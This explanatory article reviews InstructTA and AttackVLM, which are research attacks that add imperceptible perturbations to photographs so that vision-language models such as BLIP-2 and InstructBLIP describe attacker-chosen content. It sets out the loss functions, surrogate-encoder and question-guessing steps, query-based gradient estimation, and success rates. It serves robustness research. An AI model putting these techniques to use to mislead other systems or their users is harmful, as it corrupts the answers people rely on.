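# InstructTA: targeted adversarial images against vision-language models

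## Adversarial images and the AttackVLM method

InstructTA is a method for making barely noticeable changes to a photograph so that an AI model that answers questions about images responds as though the photograph showed something the attacker chose in advance. Wang, Ji and colleagues, five researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, introduced it in a December 2023 preprint, *Instruction-Tuned Targeted Attack for Large Vision-Language Models*. They revised it in January 2024, June 2024 and October 2026. The latest version has a sixth author and covers attacks on six models instead of five. It is laid out like a journal article, but no journal is named.

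Much of InstructTA comes from an earlier attack of 2023, AttackVLM. Both exploit the way in which developers assemble these models from separate parts.

### How a vision-language model answers a question

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image x and a text instruction p, often a question, and returns a text answer y = F(x, p). Most LVLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors called features. A connector converts the features into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes the answer from the converted features and the instruction.

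Developers rarely train all of this from scratch. BLIP-2, an LVLM from 2023, connects an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on such models, both stay frozen (unchanged) while the developers train only the connector. The connector's main part is the Q-Former, a small network with a fixed set of query vectors. According to *DeepInsert* (2025), there are 32 of these, each 768 numbers long. Through cross-attention, each query collects a weighted mixture of features from different parts of the image. The language model receives only the resulting 32 vectors, not the encoder's full output.

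Reusing parts across models helps attackers. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) attached the same vision encoder to four language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. An image that misleads the encoder may well mislead all four systems.

InstructBLIP also differs from BLIP-2 in a way that InstructTA depends on. BLIP-2's Q-Former receives only the image, so the condensed vectors are the same whether the user asks about the colour of a car or the number of people beside it. InstructBLIP feeds the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. Inside the Q-Former, the words of the instruction interact with the queries, which then extract features suited to the question. These instruction-aware features therefore differ between questions about the same image.

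### Adversarial images and what the attacker knows

An adversarial image is one that carries a small, deliberately computed change, or perturbation, that causes a model to misread it. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if a photograph of a dog receives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if it receives the particular wrong label that the attacker wanted. An LVLM has no list of labels, so the target is a text, and success means an answer with the same meaning, in whatever words. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

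$$\max_{x'} \; S(F(x', p),\, y_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial one, y_t the target text, and S a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget, which prevents any pixel value from changing by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, the usual choice, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Such changes are hard to see, but the attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, and many small shifts in well-chosen directions can add up to a large change in the features.

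Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of finding those directions. The attacker first defines a loss, a number that falls as the model's features or answer approach the target. The gradient of the loss indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. PGD moves every value by the same small step η in the direction that reduces the loss, clips any value that has left its permitted range back to the edge, and repeats:

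$$x'_{k} = \mathcal{S}_\epsilon\big(x'_{k-1} - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L})\big), \qquad x'_0 = x$$

where 𝒮_ε is the clipping. AttackVLM and InstructTA both use a step of 1 and a budget of 8, so a pixel value can reach the edge of its range in eight steps. Both run 100, which leaves plenty of room for values to turn back as the rest of the image changes around them.

Computing a gradient this way requires the model's internal parameters, which attackers do not always have. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's full structure and parameters, a black-box attacker has only its inputs and outputs, and gray-box covers everything between. In InstructTA, the gray-box attacker knows which vision encoder the model under attack (the victim)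 uses, but not its language model or its instructions. Wang and colleagues add that the attacker knows the victim's field of use, such as diagnosis from CT scans. They argue that developers often disclose their encoder in technical reports, while a company that runs a specialised service keeps its built-in instructions private. This seems reasonable for services that run on open models, but it does not hold for a system whose maker publishes nothing about the encoder.

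AttackVLM combines two ways of attacking a victim model whose parameters the attacker does not have. The first is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters the attacker does have, and hope that the image also works on the victim. Transferability is how well the image works on the victim. The second is to query the victim with many slightly different images and infer from its answers which changes help.

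### The three objectives of AttackVLM

Zhao and colleagues (2023) presented AttackVLM in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They assume an attacker with black-box access to the victim model and a targeted goal, and they define three objectives, each with "MF" (matching features) in its name.

MF-it matches the image to the target text. It needs a surrogate made of two encoders, one for images (f) and one for text (g), whose training has given pictures and their captions similar vectors. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, is such a pair. The attacker adjusts the image until its vector lies as close as possible to the vector of the target text:

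$$\max_{x'} \; f(x')^{T} g(y_t)$$

The product of the two vectors grows as they come to point in the same direction.

MF-ii matches the image to another image. A text-to-image generator h, such as Stable Diffusion, first produces a picture of what the target text describes. The attacker then brings the adversarial image close to that picture, using the image encoder alone:

$$\max_{x'} \; f(x')^{T} f(h(y_t))$$

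Both of these run entirely on the surrogate. MF-tt, by contrast, compares text with text and involves the victim itself. The attacker submits the adversarial image with a question p, collects the answer, and measures how close the answer is to the target:

$$\max_{x'} \; g(F(x', p))^{T} g(y_t)$$

PGD needs the gradient of this quantity, which black-box access does not provide, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it. Write s(x′) for the similarity above. The attacker adds random noise δ to the image N times, queries the victim each time, and records how much the similarity rose or fell:

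$$\nabla s(x') \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, s(x' + \sigma\delta_n) - s(x') \,\big]\, \delta_n$$

MF-tt gives a positive weight to noise patterns that moved the answer towards the target and a negative weight to those that moved it away, then uses the weighted average as the gradient. It samples N = 100 noise patterns at a scale of σ = 8. The estimate is crude because it combines only 100 random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions (for a 224-by-224 image). MF-tt takes eight PGD steps with 100 noisy images each, so a single picture requires about 800 queries to the victim model, which a company that monitors its service might notice.

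For this reason, MF-tt starts the main experiments from an image that MF-ii has already altered, rather than from the clean photograph, and refines it within the same overall budget of 8. Zhao and colleagues also tried different splits of the budget between the surrogate stage and the query stage, using UniDiffuser, a model that generates both images and text, as the victim. A mixture worked better than either stage alone.

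### What AttackVLM achieved

Zhao and colleagues took their clean images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired each image with a target text, a random caption from COCO, which is a collection of captioned everyday scenes. They asked every victim model the same question, "what is the content of this image?", though they kept to it less strictly in the demonstrations with MiniGPT-4, a conversational model. They scored each answer by its similarity to the target text, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

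Even for an unaltered photograph, the model's answer gets a CLIP score of around 0.4 against an unrelated caption, because both are short English descriptions of scenes. The attack's effect is the increase above that baseline.

| Victim | Clean image | MF-it | MF-ii | MF-ii, then MF-tt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
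| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The MF-it results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimal places under all five text encoders, although the two models' clean scores differ. This is very unlikely to be chance. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the BLIP-2 figure of 0.483 is less certain than the figures around it.

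MF-ii beat MF-it on every victim model. This surprised Zhao and colleagues, who suspect that matching an image directly to a text overfits to the surrogate. In a separate white-box test on 50,000 images, both objectives brought the adversarial image closer to the target text when similarity was measured with the surrogates. So MF-it works on the surrogate but loses much of its effect when the image is transferred to another model.

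How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the victim model. MF-ii raised the score by about 0.3 on BLIP and UniDiffuser and by 0.09 on BLIP-2, but barely changed it on LLaVA (from 0.388 to 0.400). Model size does not explain these differences, since Img2Prompt, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted the attack almost as well as LLaVA, with 13.3 billion, while MiniGPT-4, the largest of the six, did not. The vision components seem to explain them better. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 share a vision encoder and Q-Former but have different language models, and MF-ii gained about as much on MiniGPT-4 (0.105) as on BLIP-2 (0.091). These are only two models, but the result is what one would expect if the perturbation acts through the encoder, and it suggests that knowing the victim's encoder would help an attacker. The encoder cannot fully explain the differences, though, because LLaVA's encoder is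 a CLIP model, the same family as the surrogates, and transfer still failed there.

With queries, MF-tt raised the scores on the resistant models, from 0.400 to 0.542 on LLaVA and from 0.476 to 0.791 on Img2Prompt. Their earlier resistance therefore came from the surrogate pointing the attack in the wrong direction, not from deep robustness. The size of these gains may overstate the attack's success, because MF-tt directly maximises the similarity of text vectors, which is also what the CLIP score measures. However, the scores on BLIP-2 rose by about 0.09 to 0.11 under each of the five encoders, which would not happen if the attack had merely exploited the quirks of one of them. A larger gap in the evidence is that average scores don't show how many images succeeded. A rise from 0.452 to 0.638 could come from a minority of complete successes or from a general drift towards the target.

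Zhao and colleagues also varied the budget between 2 and 64. They argue for 8 because larger budgets visibly degraded the image while the effect on the answers levelled off. When they amplified a perturbation and gave it to a captioning model on its own, the caption was unrelated to the target text. They tested only image files fed directly to a model, not images that had been printed and photographed.

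### The unknown question

In these experiments the attacker knows the question, since it never changes. In a deployed service, the company may have added its own instructions and users may ask anything, and the attacker sees neither. MF-it and MF-ii leave the question out of the calculation, and MF-tt tunes the image to the answers that one question produces. Scores for a single, very general question are weak evidence of what happens when someone asks how many people are in the picture. This is the first gap that Wang and colleagues try to address.

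The second concerns which features to match. This choice matters because a budget of 8 allows only a partial match. If an attacker could make the encoder's entire output identical to its output for the target picture, the rest of the model would process both images identically. CLIP condenses an image into one overall vector, and MF-ii matches that vector. A Q-Former works from the encoder's more detailed output, and in InstructBLIP it selects from that output according to the question. Two images can match in their overall vector but still differ in the details that a given question requires.

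Dai and colleagues tested how much one InstructBLIP model relies on this selection by removing the instruction from its Q-Former. The model's average score on the datasets it had trained on fell from 94.1 to 89.8, and its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with images, fell from 70.4 to 63.4. The selection therefore helps, but the model keeps most of its ability without it. Selection also happens only in models whose connector takes the instruction as an input. In BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the question and the image are first combined inside the language model. The case for matching instruction-aware features is thus strongest for InstructBLIP. To compute these features, an attacker must give the Q-Former a question, but in the gray-box setting the attacker doesn't know the question.

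## How InstructTA computes an adversarial image

The attacker doesn't know what question the victim model will be asked, so InstructTA uses a language model to guess one from the answer the attacker wants the victim to give. The attacker then runs a Q-Former on the adversarial image and an image of the target, with the guessed question as its text input, and adjusts the adversarial image's pixels until the two sets of features are close. Wang and colleagues settled on this form of the method in June 2024 and kept it in the October 2026 revision.

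### What the attacker needs

The attacker never queries the victim model but must know which vision encoder it uses and have a copy of that encoder. The attacker also needs a published Q-Former that takes instructions as input and works with a suitable encoder. The attacker does not need to know the victim's field of use, because a language model infers the question from the target text alone.

InstructBLIP satisfies the last condition for one encoder. Dai and colleagues released all their models, which use the ViT-g/14 encoder from EVA-CLIP, a family of models similar to CLIP. InstructTA's surrogate consists of this encoder and InstructBLIP's Q-Former, without a language model. An attacker cannot simply attach the same Q-Former to another encoder, because the Q-Former was trained on the output of ViT-g/14.

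The surrogate has more in common with some victims than the vision encoder. Dai and colleagues initialized InstructBLIP's Q-Former from BLIP-2's, which MiniGPT-4 also uses, so an attack on BLIP-2 or MiniGPT-4 benefits from a related connector as well as an identical encoder. If the victim is InstructBLIP itself, the attacker may have its exact Q-Former, though each version of InstructBLIP has its own. Only the language model and the question would then be unknown.

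### From target text to target image

The attacker begins with a clean image x and a target text y_t. The surrogate computes features for images, not for answers, so the attacker uses Stable Diffusion to turn the text into a target image, x_t = h(y_t), as in MF-ii. The attacker does this once, before the optimisation starts. It requires no gradient from the generator, so a commercial service such as Midjourney would also work, as Zhao and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*.

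Any mistake in the generated image becomes part of the target. Wang and colleagues show a failed attack on LLaVA-1.5 in which the target text described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes, one man and no woman. The victim's answer mentioned giraffes but did not describe the whole group. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the generated image. This is plausible, but LLaVA-1.5 has a different vision encoder from the surrogate, so poor transfer could also explain the result.

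### Guessing the question

Next, GPT-4 receives the target text and returns an instruction p′ that the text could plausibly answer. The Q-Former needs an instruction as input, and an arbitrary one might direct it to details unrelated to the target.

In one example from the paper, the real instruction was "What are the essential components depicted in this image?", but GPT-4 guessed a question about what is in the picture "related to food". The guess is the right type of question, since both call for a list of what the picture shows, but it is narrower. GPT-4 is given only the answer, and it cannot tell from a description of food whether the question was about food or about the picture in general. If the target image showed a meal with two people at the table, the real question would cover the people, but a Q-Former given the guessed question might give them little weight.

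In practice the guess could be less accurate. For the experiments, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote each target text as an answer to the real instruction, so the text is likely to contain clues to that instruction. An attacker who does not know the instruction has to write a target text that may lack those clues.

GPT-4 then paraphrases the guess nine times, which together with the original gives a set Q of n = 10 instructions. The paraphrases are meant to stop the perturbation from depending on one exact wording. They cannot correct a wrong guess, because a paraphrased question about food is still about food. Wang and colleagues compared the instructions using CLIP scores. On average, a paraphrase scores 0.943 against the guess it came from but only 0.828 against the real instruction, about the same as the guess itself (0.829). It is hard to say whether 0.83 is close,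 because they give no score for two unrelated instructions, and any two requests to describe a picture have a lot in common.

### Comparing features under the guessed question

The surrogate, written M, takes an image and an instruction and returns instruction-aware features. Its encoder divides a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches and outputs one vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related attack, gives the sizes for InstructBLIP. The encoder outputs 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers each, about 362,000 numbers in total, while the Q-Former's 32 vectors contain only 24,576.

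The instruction affects this selection indirectly, through the queries. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, designed the Q-Former so that its queries and a text can share self-attention layers, where their vectors exchange information. Only the queries have direct access to the image, through cross-attention layers in every second block. BLIP-2 used this text input only in training, not when answering questions.

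With a single guessed instruction, the attacker minimises the squared distance between the features of the two images:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| M(x', p') - M(x_t, p') \|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The distance is the sum of the squared differences over all 24,576 numbers. If it were zero, InstructBLIP's language model would answer the guessed question as it would for the target image.

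With the full set of instructions, the attacker minimises the average distance:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{p'_i,\, p'_j \in Q} \; \| M(x', p'_i) - M(x_t, p'_j) \|_2^2$$

Here the adversarial image and the target image each get their own randomly drawn instruction, p′_i and p′_j. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write a_i for the features of the adversarial image under instruction i, and b_j for those of the target image under instruction j. Because the two draws are independent, the average splits up:

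$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a_i - b_j\|^2 = \|\bar{a} - \bar{b}\|^2 + \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b)$$

The bars denote averages over the set Q, and Var is the mean squared distance from that average. The attacker cannot change Var(b), because the target image is fixed. Lowering the remaining terms brings the adversarial image's average features closer to the target's and makes its features vary less across wordings. This suits an attacker who wants the same false answer however the user phrases the question.

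Drawing the instructions separately also means that the loss does not reward an adversarial image for matching the target image's features on each question, as it would if both images received the same instruction at each step. The difference is probably small for ten paraphrases of one question. It could matter a great deal for questions that differ in meaning, since separate draws would penalise the image for any change in its features from one question to another.

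### Adding the image as a whole

The Q-Former term is only as good as the guess behind it. Wang and colleagues therefore combine it with the similarity from MF-it, which involves no question at all:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| M(x', p'_i) - M(x_t, p'_j) \|_2^2 \; - \; f(x')^{T} g(y_t)$$

f is the victim's vision encoder and g is the text encoder that its developers trained alongside it. The similarity has a minus sign because PGD lowers the loss, and the similarity should rise. Because f and g each produce a single vector, the MF-it term captures the overall content of the picture. In the meal example, the Q-Former term may concentrate on the dishes, while the MF-it term moves the image towards everything in the target text, including the people if the text mentions them.

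The MF-it term also bypasses Stable Diffusion. In the giraffe example, the target text mentions a woman who is missing from the target image, so only the MF-it term could push the adversarial image towards including her. This may be a good reason to prefer MF-it to MF-ii here, since MF-ii would use the target image, which the Q-Former term already uses. MF-ii did better in the AttackVLM experiments, but MF-it's weakness there was transfer to other models, which should matter less when the attacker has the victim's own encoder.

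The formula weights the two terms equally, although one is a sum of 24,576 squared differences and the other is a single similarity. Each term's influence on the pixels therefore depends on how the features are scaled. The MF-it term also requires a vision encoder with a matching text encoder, as in CLIP and its relatives, so it can't be used with an encoder trained on images alone.

In the October 2026 version, three of the victim models (CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter) use vision encoders other than ViT-g/14. For these, Wang and colleagues compute the MF-it term with the victim's own encoder but still compute the Q-Former term with InstructBLIP's. Only the MF-it term therefore uses the attacker's knowledge of the victim, while the Q-Former term has to transfer from one encoder to another, as in AttackVLM.

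### The optimisation

The attacker uses GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion only before the optimisation begins. PGD then starts from the clean image and runs for 100 steps. At each step the attacker draws one instruction from Q for the adversarial image and one for the target image, computes the combined loss, and backpropagates it through the Q-Former and the vision encoder to the pixels. The pixel update is the same as in AttackVLM, with a step size of 1 and a budget of 8.

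Ten instructions make 100 possible pairs, so 100 steps use each pair once on average. Each step follows the gradient for one pair rather than the average over the set. Over many steps, changes to the image that help under most wordings accumulate, while those that help under one wording and hurt under another tend to cancel out.

The gradient does not pass through any model that generates text, so the attacker does not need the victim's language model. This also keeps the computation modest. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The method produces one image, which the attacker uses unchanged with any question.

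### The name and the earlier version

In InstructTA, Wang and colleagues use a set of instructions to tune only the pixel values of one image. They train no weights, leaving the encoder and the Q-Former as their developers released them. The name "instruction-tuned" is therefore misleading, because instruction tuning normally means training a model's weights on tasks written as instructions. Dai and colleagues did this with InstructBLIP, training its Q-Former for up to 60,000 steps on 16 graphics processors.

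In the January 2024 version, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the guessed instruction again at every step, so a run of 100 steps needed at least 100 requests to an outside service, and a second run might have used different wordings. The June 2024 version uses a fixed set of instructions, which needs fewer requests, makes the attack easier to reproduce, and allows researchers to test how the number of instructions affects it.

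The January version also had two variants, one with the MF-it similarity as its global term and one with MF-ii. Wang and colleagues compared them on BLIP-2 with questions that require reasoning about a picture, and their success counts differed by only five out of 1,000 images. This suggests that they lost little by dropping the MF-ii variant in June.

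## What the experiments show and whether the instructions matter

In Wang and colleagues' tests, InstructTA produces the attacker's chosen answer more often than MF-it or MF-ii on almost every model. Its advantage seems to come mostly from combining the Q-Former's features with the MF-it similarity. The evidence that guessing the question helps is much weaker.

### The test

Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They picked 1,000 COCO images as targets and randomly gave each image one of 11 instructions, which they adapted from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a public collection of questions and answers about pictures. GPT-4V followed the instruction for each COCO image, and its answer became the target text. The victim model then received an altered photograph with the same instruction, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's answer described the same things as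 the target text.

This is a harder test than AttackVLM's, which used one fixed question. But the 11 instructions are similar in meaning, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell much from the results about how well the attack works with narrow questions, such as how many people are in a picture. The judge seems to make few false positives. In one BLIP-2 test, it accepted only 2 of the 1,000 answers about unaltered photographs.

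### Successes on each model

The table gives the number of successes per 1,000 images. The first five rows come from the June 2024 version. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues replaced LLaVA with LLaVA-1.5 and added Otter. The last two columns compare InstructTA with whichever of MF-it and MF-ii did better.

| Victim | MF-it | MF-ii | InstructTA | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
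| BLIP-2 | 401 | 414 | 519 | 105 | 4.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 233 | 223 | 300 | 67 | 3.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 121 | 128 | 164 | 36 | 2.3 |
| CogVLM | 71 | 63 | 103 | 32 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA | 32 | 30 | 36 | 4 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18 | 10 | 41 | 23 | 3.0 |
| Otter | 17 | 18 | 37 | 19 | 2.6 |

The standard error indicates how much a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, would vary by chance if someone repeated the test with other images:

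$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With n = 1,000, the standard error of the gap is about 22 images for BLIP-2 and 8 for LLaVA. Chance rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors, so the gain of 105 images on BLIP-2 is almost certainly real, while the gain of 4 on LLaVA is indistinguishable from chance. The formula is for attacks run on separate sets of images, but both attacks used the same 1,000, so the true error is probably smaller. The LLaVA result is still inconclusive, because even if InstructTA succeeded on all 32 images where MF-it did and on four more, chance alone would favor InstructTA on all four 1 time in 16, as often as a coin lands heads four times in a row.

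The gain on LLaVA-1.5 is real, but the attack still fails on 96% of images. MiniGPT-4 is much harder to attack than BLIP-2, although the two share a vision encoder and Q-Former. The language model, or the kind of answer it tends to write, therefore strongly affects how often the attack succeeds, even when the attacker has the model's vision encoder.

CLIP scores rank the victim models differently from the judge. InstructTA gets a higher CLIP score on InstructBLIP (0.697) than on BLIP-2 (0.588), yet far fewer of its attacks on InstructBLIP are successes according to the judge. This is possibly because CLIP scores depend partly on how closely an answer matches the target text in length and style, whereas the judge's verdict depends on whether the content is the same. Whatever the reason, CLIP scores are a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds, at least when comparing models. This also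 weakens comparisons between victim models in the AttackVLM experiments, which relied on CLIP scores alone.

Success rates also depend on the target texts. In the January 2024 version, Wang and colleagues took both the instructions and target texts from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, and MF-it succeeded 259 times on MiniGPT-4 instead of 121. Comparing attacks is therefore more informative than any single rate.

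A larger perturbation budget helps up to a point. On BLIP-2, InstructTA succeeded on 12.7% of images with a budget of 2, 51.9% with 8 and 60.5% with 16. The January version, which used easier targets, reached 74.6% at 16 and 74.0% at 64, so about a quarter of the attacks still failed at the larger budget. Some of those failures may come from target images that do not match their text, and others from answers that leave out part of the target. Giving BLIP-2 the target images themselves would show how many failures are unrelated to the perturbation.

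### What the paraphrases add

Wang and colleagues measured the effects of the paraphrases and the MF-it term on BLIP-2 in two separate experiments. Combining their figures gives a success rate for every combination:

| | Without MF-it | With MF-it |
|---|---|---|
| One guessed instruction | 32.4% | 50.4% |
| Ten instructions | 47.2% | 51.9% |

Without MF-it, paraphrasing raises the success rate by 14.8 percentage points. With MF-it, it adds only 1.5 points, which is less than one standard error, so an attacker using the full method could apparently skip the paraphrases and lose very little. This reading is an inference from Wang and colleagues' figures, which they do not arrange this way, and it conflicts with their emphasis on paraphrasing as the source of the attack's transferability.

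Adding the Q-Former features to MF-it makes the attack more successful. MF-it alone succeeded on 40.1% of images, and adding the Q-Former term with a single guessed instruction raised this to 50.4%. That term alone reached 32.4%.

Paraphrasing and MF-it probably correct the same weakness, the perturbation's dependence on one exact wording. Paraphrasing averages over ten wordings, and MF-it uses an objective that ignores the question, so once either is in place, the other has little left to correct.

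BLIP-2 is also an odd choice for testing whether instructions matter, because its Q-Former never receives the question. InstructBLIP's does, so if instruction-aware features were the main reason for the attack's success, InstructTA should have its largest advantage there. But its gains over the better baseline were effectively equal, given the size of the standard errors. It produced 29% more successes on InstructBLIP, 28% more on MiniGPT-4 and 25% more on BLIP-2.

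Two further tests by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, they shuffled the instructions so that BLIP-2 received a different question from the one the target text answered. InstructTA succeeded 561 times, up from 519, while MF-it and MF-ii each succeeded 419 times. This is evidence that the attack transfers across instructions, as Wang and colleagues say, but MF-it transferred just as well without using any instruction. The test also used only the 11 similar instructions, so a mismatched question was still close to the original.

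The other test used the January version's reasoning questions, such as what a man in a kitchen might intend to do. On BLIP-2, the variant of InstructTA that includes MF-it succeeded 566 times and MF-it alone 547 times, a difference of less than one standard error. Unaltered photographs counted as successes 381 times because the wording of some questions gives away the answer, which leaves fewer cases where a better attack could make a difference. Still, these were the most varied questions Wang and colleagues tried, and InstructTA had no clear lead on them.

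To measure how much GPT-4's guessed instruction helps, someone would have to run InstructTA on InstructBLIP with that instruction and again with an unrelated one. Research on other attacks includes similar experiments.

### Evidence from other attacks

An attack on one part of a picture can leave answers about the rest correct. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, altered COCO images so that the vision encoder no longer recognised the main object. With a budget of 8, InstructBLIP's accuracy at naming that object fell from 89.9% to 21.1%. Its accuracy on VQA v2, a set of varied questions about COCO images, fell less, from 76.1% to 56.3%. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 failed to recognise two sheep but correctly answered questions about other parts of the scene.

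Cui and colleagues conclude that attacks are weaker when the question isn't about the attacked object. They found that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell most on "what" questions, such as those about animals or colours, and least on questions beginning with words like "is" or "can". Guessing may explain part of the difference, since a model that gets nothing useful from the image can still answer about half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, but the sheep example suggests that guessing doesn't explain all of it.

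The same thing can happen in a targeted attack. In an example from the January version of InstructTA, BLIP-2 described an image altered with MF-it as showing a man and a woman with elephants in a zoo. The man and woman were in the original photograph, and the elephants in a zoo were in the target. A user who asked only about the people would have received a correct answer. InstructTA's target texts describe whole scenes rather than single objects, but a user can always ask about something they do not mention, and the experiments do not measure how the victim model answers such questions.

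Text supplied with the question can also weaken an attack. When Cui and colleagues added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt, InstructBLIP's accuracy under attack rose from 21.1% to 66.9%. They suspect that the model sometimes answered from the description alone. Few services would have such a description, but many have built-in instructions, which could affect an attack in ways that testing with 11 short requests would not reveal.

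Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the attacker needs the right question. Their untargeted attack, QAVA, pushes the Q-Former's features of an image as far as possible from their original values, so that the model answers incorrectly. They ran it on InstructBLIP with 32 images and 50 questions about each, and compared an attacker who knew all 50 with one who used random questions about other images. They measured accuracy with VQA scores from 0 to 100, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

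| Questions used in the attack | Loss on Q-Former features | Loss on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.00 | 78.00 |
| The 50 real questions | 44.41 | 42.41 |
| 1 random question | 45.70 | 62.81 |
| 10 random questions | 44.85 | 57.61 |
| 25 random questions | 44.07 | 54.53 |

When the attack's loss uses Q-Former features, ten random questions do as well as the 50 real ones, and even one random question comes close. Questions that MiniGPT-4 wrote for each image did not significantly improve the results. But when the loss depends on the language model's final answer, the real questions give the attacker a large advantage. Zhang and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for why irrelevant questions work so well with Q-Former features. Perhaps much of what the Q-Former extracts from an image is the same whatever the question, so a large change under one question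 carries over to others.

This is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that InstructTA needs GPT-4's guess. An untargeted attack succeeds if the features move far enough in almost any direction, because most answers are wrong, but a targeted attack has to bring them close to one set of values. An image could match the target's features under an irrelevant question and still lack the details needed to answer the real one. It would then spoil the original answer without producing the one the attacker wanted.

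CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack) is a targeted attack designed to work under many questions. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full access to the victim model and a budget of 16. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered with the exact target text, usually the word "unknown". CroPA adjusts the image to make the target text more likely, while adjusting the numerical representation of the prompt to make that text less likely, so the image has to work even under prompts altered to counteract it. The attacker then discards the altered prompts and uses only the image.

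*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and largely confirmed the results. On Flamingo, an older vision-language model, images optimised with one prompt produced "unknown" in 28.7% of tests. Optimising with several prompts raised this to 61.0%, and CroPA reached 77.1%. The original figures were 22%, 62% and 74%. Success still depended heavily on the type of question. In the reproduction, CroPA succeeded on 98.8% of questions about specific details of an image, but on only 42.0% of requests for a caption.

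Several prompts therefore work far better than one in this targeted attack, which seems to support InstructTA's use of paraphrases. Luo and colleagues also found that the benefit levels off at about ten prompts, the number InstructTA uses. But CroPA's loss depends on the final answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of questions matters with that kind of loss even in an untargeted attack. They found that it has almost no effect on attacks that use Q-Former features, as InstructTA does. CroPA's prompts also differ in meaning and task, while InstructTA's are rewordings of one question.

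One of the extensions by Mittal and colleagues resembles InstructTA's combination of losses. Before running CroPA, they altered the image so that its vision-encoder features resembled those of a generated picture of the target. This step doesn't use a question. With "bomb" as the target text, it raised the success rate on BLIP-2 from 84.3% to 92.6%. They also report gains for other target texts, but for two of these, the BLIP-2 results without the extra step are identical to the Flamingo results to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error. The "bomb" result is consistent with InstructTA's ablation, where a loss that doesn't depend on the question made the attack more effective.

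### Missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues did not compare InstructTA with AttackVLM's strongest form, which runs MF-ii and then MF-tt. They ran MF-tt on its own, starting from the clean photograph, and in the test with shuffled instructions it succeeded only 3 times in 1,000, one more than unaltered photographs. MF-ii on its own, using the victim's own encoder, succeeded 414 times on BLIP-2, compared with 519 for InstructTA. Refining the MF-ii images through queries might have closed some or all of that gap. The comparison would not be entirely fair to InstructTA, which needs no queries, but it would show how much success an attacker loses by avoiding them.

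The October 2026 version adds M-Attack, a more recent method that compares randomly cropped parts of the adversarial image with the target image. It succeeded only 17 times on BLIP-2. Wang and colleagues do not state the settings they used, so it is unclear whether M-Attack had access to the victim's encoder. If it did not, the result mostly reflects InstructTA's access to that encoder.

The results on LLaVA and CogVLM may also be a poor guide to how well InstructTA works on an unfamiliar encoder, because the MF-it term used the victim's own encoder. Even with part of the right surrogate, the attack succeeded on only 3.6% of images for LLaVA and 10.3% for CogVLM. LLaVA has no Q-Former and passes the encoder's features to the language model through a simple projection, so matching one overall vector may leave too much of the original image intact.

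MF-it succeeds far less often without the victim model's encoder. In the January version, Wang and colleagues also ran it with a CLIP encoder that none of the three victims used. Its successes out of 1,000 fell from 519 to 2 on BLIP-2, from 292 to 0 on InstructBLIP, and from 259 to 0 on MiniGPT-4. Access to the right encoder therefore matters far more than anything InstructTA adds to MF-it, although researchers have since developed attacks that don't need it.

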